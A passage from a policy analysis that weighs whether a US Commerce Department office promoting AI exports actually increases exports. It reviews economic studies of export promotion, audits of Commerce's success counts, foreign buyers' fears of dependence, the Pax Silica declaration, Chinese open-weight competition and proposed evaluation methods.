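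The Center has been open for only about nine months, so its lack of results is weak evidence that it isn't working. A foreign government can easily take longer than that to buy a data center. But Commerce could already publish simpler figures, such as how many companies have contacted the office and how many introductions it has made.

The available numbers, 78 applications and 33 designated consortia, are for the Exports Program, and a designation doesn't mean that a consortium has sold anything. Even a sale adds to American exports only if it wouldn't have happened without the government's help.

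That condition is hard to check. Salesforce leads a designated consortium, and Stan reported that the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If another government buys from Salesforce next year, the sale may be due entirely to the company's own sales team.

### What studies of export promotion have found

Economists have studied similar agencies in other countries for years. The main problem in these studies is selection bias, because companies that ask for help differ from those that don't.

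Suppose the hypothetical stroke-detection company hires an experienced foreign sales manager in January and contacts the Center in February. Two years later it exports $500,000 of software a year, while another company that never considered exporting still sells nothing abroad. Comparing the two would credit the Center with the whole $500,000, including any sales the manager would have made without its help. Such comparisons can also understate the Center's effect, if companies seek government help because their sales are falling.

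Researchers reduce the problem by matching each assisted company with unassisted ones of similar size, industry and export history, then comparing how much each group's exports change, a method called matched difference-in-differences. If average exports rise from $1 million to $1.5 million at assisted companies and from $1 million to $1.3 million at unassisted ones, the estimated effect is $200,000 per company rather than $500,000. Swinburne University (2019) used this design to evaluate the tailored services of Austrade, Australia's trade promotion agency, with data on 2,842 organizations. But researchers can match companies only on recorded characteristics, and business records don't show that a founder has just decided to expand abroad.

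Canada's Trade Commissioner Service does much the same job as the US Commercial Service. Van Biesebroeck, Yu and Chen (2010), in *The Impact of Trade Promotion Services on Canadian Exporter Performance*, linked the Canadian service's client records to national data on exporters and other businesses from 1999 to 2006. Exporters that used the service exported about 18% more than comparable exporters that didn't. This estimate is of little use for predicting results for the stroke-detection company, which has no exports.

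A 2008 study of Peruvian exporters by Christian Volpe Martincus and Jerónimo Carballo also used matching. They found that assisted companies' exports grew mainly because the companies entered new countries and sold new products abroad. This is encouraging for the Center because commercial officers mostly help companies enter new countries.

The effect of export promotion seems to depend on the type of company and the type of help. The UK government reported in a review of evaluation methods that promotion has larger effects on the growth of exports, employment and turnover at small and medium-sized companies than at others. It also cited a later version of the Canadian study, which found that tailored advice did more for exports than information alone. If the same is true of AI exporters, the Center's specialists should be more useful than its web pages or ITA's chatbot.

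The closest American evidence is a Census Bureau working paper on the Commercial Service's clients, *Statistics on the International Trade Administration's Global Markets Program*. Using the service was associated with faster export growth and, among small businesses, with growing employment. The results were less favorable for large firms. These are correlations that several sources of bias could affect, and the research was not an evaluation of the service.

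### Whether a whole country exports more

Studies of individual companies can miss what economists call displacement. If a hospital buys the stroke software instead of another American company's product, the assisted company's exports rise without increasing total US exports. Displacement could be common in AI, where American companies often compete for the same foreign customer. Commerce's rules also let it support rival consortia for the same deal.

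Comparing whole countries avoids this problem. In the best-known study, *Export Promotion Agencies: Do They Work?* (2010), Daniel Lederman, Marcelo Olarreaga and Lucy Payton used a survey of agencies to compare promotion budgets with exports across 103 countries. A 10% larger budget was associated with roughly 0.6% to 1% more exports, and the effect shrank as budgets grew. The comparison has its own selection problem, because countries that already export a lot can afford bigger agencies.

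The International Trade Centre's *Quantifying trade and investment support institutions' impact on trade performance and GDP* describes a later University of Geneva study that combined surveys from 2005, 2010 and 2014, covering 94 countries in total. Because the surveys were repeated, the team could examine what happened when an agency's budget changed, so permanent differences between countries mattered less. The team estimated that each extra dollar spent on promotion generated about $87 in exports and $384 in GDP.

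The GDP figure is surprisingly large. It could be right only if exporting greatly benefits companies that don't export. Perhaps it does, but governments may also give their agencies more money when the economy is already doing well, which would inflate the estimate. The study is better evidence that export promotion usually helps than that a dollar spent in San Francisco will return $87.

### How Commerce counts its successes

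Official figures for American export promotion are much larger than these studies would suggest. Of the three in the table, the first two come from the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Export Counselling*, and the last from the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026).

| Period | Part of Commerce | Total |
|---|---|---|
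| Fiscal year 2023 | ITA | More than $170 billion in exports |
| Fiscal year 2024 | Commercial Service | $109 billion in exports |
| 20 January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | Advocacy Center | More than $383 billion in deals, with $322.6 billion in US export content |

The totals cover different offices and periods, so they don't show a trend. The latest, $383 billion, covers 216 signed contracts, an average of about $1.8 billion each. A few aircraft orders can change such a total substantially. The Congressional Research Service mentions ITA press releases on the Commercial Service's part in a $30 billion Boeing sale to Turkey's national airline. If Commerce included that sale, it would be about 8% of the total.

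A rough calculation suggests that companies might have won much of the total anyway. If each dollar of the $562 million Congress gave ITA for fiscal 2026 brought in $87 of exports, the Geneva average, ITA would raise exports by about $49 billion a year. The Advocacy Center's figure for US export content works out to about $184 billion a year. The Geneva average may not apply to the United States, and contracts signed now may lead to exports over many years. But the gap is too wide to treat the official total as the amount by which ITA raised exports.

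The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined some of the records behind such claims in *National Export Initiative* (2011). The Commercial Service's term "export success" covered sales and commercial agreements, but also various other kinds of help abroad, including helping a client "avoid harm through due diligence". A background check that kept a company away from a bad partner could therefore count as a success. Such checks are useful, but they might not produce any exports.

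Only 5% of the 37,350 successes from fiscal 2008 to 2010 involved a company's first foreign sale. Another 60% came from companies selling more in countries where they already exported. GAO also found undercounting, because clients often didn't report the dollar value of their successes. ITA changed its main measure after a review in 2013. GAO later reported that in each of the five years to 2020, Commerce met its target for the share of clients achieving their export objectives.

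That measure is also weak because a client can achieve its objective without having needed ITA, and the client's own estimate of how much ITA helped is partly a guess. According to the Global Entrepreneurship Network, clients credited ITA's assistance with raising their annual revenue by an average of 9%, or $1.9 million. That implies average revenue of about $21 million, so the typical 15-person startup probably shouldn't expect the same gain.

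The harshest audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *ITA Did Not Effectively Resolve Foreign Trade Barriers* (2023), examined ITA's work to remove foreign rules that block American exports. It took a statistical sample of 83 of the 691 successes ITA recorded from fiscal 2017 to 2021. For 39 of the 83 (47%), the files had no documents to support the claim that ITA had resolved the barrier. At that rate, about 325 of the 691 would lack such documents.

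One case that ITA counted as a success involved a proposed foreign regulation that could have halved an American company's revenue. ITA persuaded the foreign government to postpone the final version for five months and hold more meetings, then recorded a success even though the regulation still threatened the company. The auditors also found that staff chose cases based on personal preference, and that the backlog of unresolved cases had grown by 125% in four years.

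ITA replied that the auditors had concentrated on record-keeping, and that foreign governments often control how long a case takes. Its managers said they would rather have employees spend time with clients than upload files. ITA has a point about the records, since a missing document doesn't prove that a barrier is still there. The postponed regulation is harder to explain by missing records, because ITA's own description of that success showed that the problem wasn't solved.

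The audit covered trade barriers, so its 47% figure can't be applied to export sales. It is still relevant because the Center belongs to the same agency and hasn't said what it will count as a success. The Center could announce an introduction, a signed contract or a delivered system as one.

### Whether the findings apply to AI

Export promotion works mainly by making foreign buyers cheaper to find and helping buyers and sellers trust each other. The UK Department for International Trade's *The Impact of Publicly Funded Export Promotion Services* describes services that provide information and advice, match buyers with sellers, and help with cultural barriers. Private companies can provide these services too, so a government office adds the most where exporters couldn't easily buy the services or provide them themselves.

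The stroke-detection company has no contacts abroad, and a foreign hospital has no reason to have heard of it. Microsoft and Google already have sales teams around the world, so an introduction from the Center probably wouldn't help them much.

Some AI companies need even less help because they can sell online. A software developer in Kenya can open an account with an American AI company and start paying for a model the same afternoon. A buyer of thousands of advanced chips, by contrast, may have already chosen an American supplier but still be waiting for an export license. In that case, BIS can raise exports by approving the sale, but another meeting with a commercial officer won't help.

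The older Canadian and Peruvian studies used records of trade in goods, but much of the AI industry sells software and computing power over the internet. A company can add customers in a new country without shipping anything. The costs of winning a cautious customer, such as a hospital or a bank, may be similar for goods and software, but nobody has tested this for AI exporters.

The best argument that the Center could help large companies is that governments are major customers for AI. They buy software for tax offices and armies, and several are paying for national data centers. A minister may take a call from an American ambassador more seriously than one from a salesperson. The UK Department for International Trade notes some evidence that governments are uniquely able to provide diplomatic services, which private companies can't easily sell.

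According to GAO, official advocacy succeeded for 50 companies in fiscal 2010. Only six were small or medium-sized, and they accounted for about 1.6% of the $17.1 billion in US export content. Commercial Service officials said small companies usually cannot handle large government contracts, though many benefit as suppliers to the winners. Because embassy advocacy mostly helps big companies, the Center's introductions might help small ones most.

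Advocacy should matter most when a buyer has a close choice between an American supplier and a foreign one, such as an airline deciding between Boeing and Airbus. For the most advanced AI chips, the foreign alternative is often much weaker or unavailable, so an ambassador may have less influence on what the buyer chooses.

The November deal with Qatar permits exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars, while the entire US trade surplus with Qatar in 2025 was $2.4 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. But the deal does not record any sales. If the sales go ahead, much of the increase in exports will have come from the US government allowing trade that it had itself restricted, so the deal does not prove that governments can create huge AI exports.

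### What foreign buyers want

A commercial officer can introduce an American company to a foreign ministry, but can't make the ministry comfortable with depending on the United States. Worry about that dependence may be a bigger obstacle in AI than in most industries. A hospital can keep using an American scanner after a political dispute, at least until it needs parts. If the hospital's software runs on a model in an American data center, the software could stop working the same day.

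The AI sovereignty that Michael Kratsios offered in India only partly addresses this worry. A country that owns its servers and keeps its data at home has more control than one that rents everything from abroad, but it would still need American companies for replacement chips and many software updates.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, is skeptical of sovereignty policies for a different reason, arguing that they nearly always end up protecting local companies from American competition. It would welcome other countries into the Exports Program as long as they don't exclude American companies or favor their own. It also partly blames Washington, because many partners hear the American offer as a choice between being a customer of the United States and being a customer of China.

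It would be hard to persuade foreign governments to accept the proposed condition. The Exports Program itself favors American-made hardware and American-owned models, so those governments could reasonably ask why they shouldn't favor their own suppliers. However, Commerce's exception for partner countries' leading companies leaves some room for compromise.

The sudden loss of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June gave foreign buyers more reason to worry. So did the November chip rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, more license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. The warning may discourage smuggling, but it also means that even a country that intends to follow the rules could have its chip supply depend on how well it stops others from breaking them.

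### Pax Silica

The State Department's own answer to these fears is to make supply chains a joint project. On 15 November, participants in Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, signed a declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today printed the text. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

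The declaration's signatories agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a "shared endeavor". The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on using AI in key sectors and another on supply chains. These groups might eventually help American exporters by agreeing on security requirements or finding projects, but the declaration doesn't commit its signatories to buying anything.

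The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" by using diversified, trusted suppliers and building capabilities in each other's countries. An American cloud company could benefit if a government moves away from Chinese equipment, but a Korean chipmaker or an Indian software company could benefit just as much, sometimes at an American company's expense.

The main text uses the American term "super intelligence", but a footnote says that for some participants it refers to "artificial intelligence". Those countries accepted the term but apparently wanted it on record that they meant ordinary AI.

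Membership hasn't guaranteed easier access to American chips. Singapore became subject to the new license requirement four days after signing, while Qatar received its large chip agreement eight days after signing. There may be good reasons for both decisions, but a government deciding whether to join can see that signing won't settle how BIS treats it.

### Competition from China

American companies face very different competition in models and chips. Chinese developers release many open-weight models, which foreign companies can use without paying the developer. Running one still costs money, and the company has to handle security and updates or hire someone who can. But a cheaper model may be good enough for translating documents or answering routine customer questions.

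Open weights also help with the fear of dependence. Once a ministry has downloaded a Chinese model, neither Beijing nor the developer can switch off that copy. The model could still contain hidden weaknesses or reflect Chinese censorship, and the ministry may not be able to check for these. American open-weight models would give the ministry the same independence without a Chinese supplier, which is one reason for American companies to offer more of them.

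In 2025, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said China was pushing its open models aggressively in emerging markets and suggested that the United States and its allies respond together. For example, it said Washington and Paris could promote the efficient open-weight models that Nvidia and the French company Mistral had worked on together in countries where Chinese influence is growing. It also proposed working through aid programs that already support AI in Africa, including one funded by the UK, Canada and Sweden.

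Commerce has accepted part of this idea by allowing some foreign open-weight models in its packages. But a partly French package may produce less revenue for American companies than an all-American one, even if it does more to keep a country from choosing a Chinese supplier.

The United States had a stronger position in chips when CNAS (2025) examined the market last December. China was using the chips it made to meet demand at home, which gave American companies a "narrow window" to establish themselves in other countries. CNAS warned that large sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China could shorten that window, because China could more easily export its own chips if its companies could buy American ones for their data centers.

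Nvidia has long argued the opposite, saying that sales to China keep Chinese developers using American technology and pay for research into better chips. A large sale to China would raise this year's export total, but if CNAS is right, it could reduce American sales in Indonesia or Brazil a few years later.

A buyer can also combine American hardware with a Chinese model. Suppose a Brazilian company buys $20 million of Nvidia servers and runs a free Chinese model on them. The sale would raise exports in the trade statistics, but it wouldn't achieve the full-stack adoption that Trump's export order was meant to promote. Even the buyer of a designated package could install a Chinese model later.

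### What policy institutes recommend

Supporters of the Exports Program think the United States has unusual advantages. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment to Commerce from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, lists advanced chips, large cloud companies, software and deep capital markets. The America First Policy Institute expects American technical standards to spread along with the products. It also wants strict, consistent security rules to keep chips and cloud services from adversaries.

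These advantages can also be an argument for doing less, because if American products are so strong, companies may not need officials to sell them. Winter-Levy and Tawil want Commerce to treat the program as economic statecraft, and so to choose deals for their national purpose. By that standard, a data center with several eager investors in a wealthy, friendly city would be a poor candidate.

The Center for Data Innovation suggests a way to choose countries. Commerce would list those where companies want to sell but can't get financing or face delays, while the State and Defense Departments would list those that matter for security. The government would then look for the combination with the largest total gain. A country on both lists wouldn't automatically come first, because supporting one big commercial opportunity and one big strategic opportunity in other countries might achieve more.

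This advice is sensible but would make the program look worse by its usual measures. Projects in difficult countries take longer and fail more often, while an easy sale by a large company quickly adds a billion dollars to the total. Something similar happened after President Obama set a goal in 2010 to double exports within five years. GAO reported that the Commercial Service shifted its attention from first-time exporters to companies already selling abroad, partly because new exporters took longer to succeed.

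The Center for Data Innovation also wants officials to talk less about values and more about what buyers get. It argues that China already offers financing and practical results, and that countries compare other offers with China's. Commerce can list priority financing as a benefit, but buyers will judge it by whether the money arrives. The program's slow start hasn't helped. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported in March that delays and confusion had affected the rollout.

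Some critics oppose export promotion altogether. According to the Congressional Research Service, they see these programs as subsidies that distort markets and favor politically connected companies. Supporters reply that the programs create American jobs and help counter Chinese influence. The critics' case is stronger against government advocacy and loans, where officials have more power to choose who benefits, than against the Center's basic services, for which companies now pay full fees.

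### How Commerce could test the Center

Commerce could settle part of the argument over whether the Center raises exports by recording every company that contacts it, including those that receive no help, along with their earlier exports. Researchers could then match assisted companies with similar unassisted ones and follow both groups for several years. Much of the method already exists, because the Census Bureau has linked Commercial Service clients to its business data.

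A lottery would be a fairer test than matching. If more small companies wanted help than the Center's staff could handle, Commerce could randomly choose which ones receive a free market check and a set of introductions. The winners and losers would be equally ambitious on average, which would remove the selection problem that matching can only reduce. A lottery wouldn't work for national data centers, because there are too few of them and governments would be unlikely to agree to it.

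Congress could require a regular report on the work of ITA's Global Markets unit, or a public database of the companies the Commercial Service has helped, with confidential business information removed, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. The database would be most useful for judging the Center if it separated first-time exporters from large companies and showed which introductions had led to a sale.
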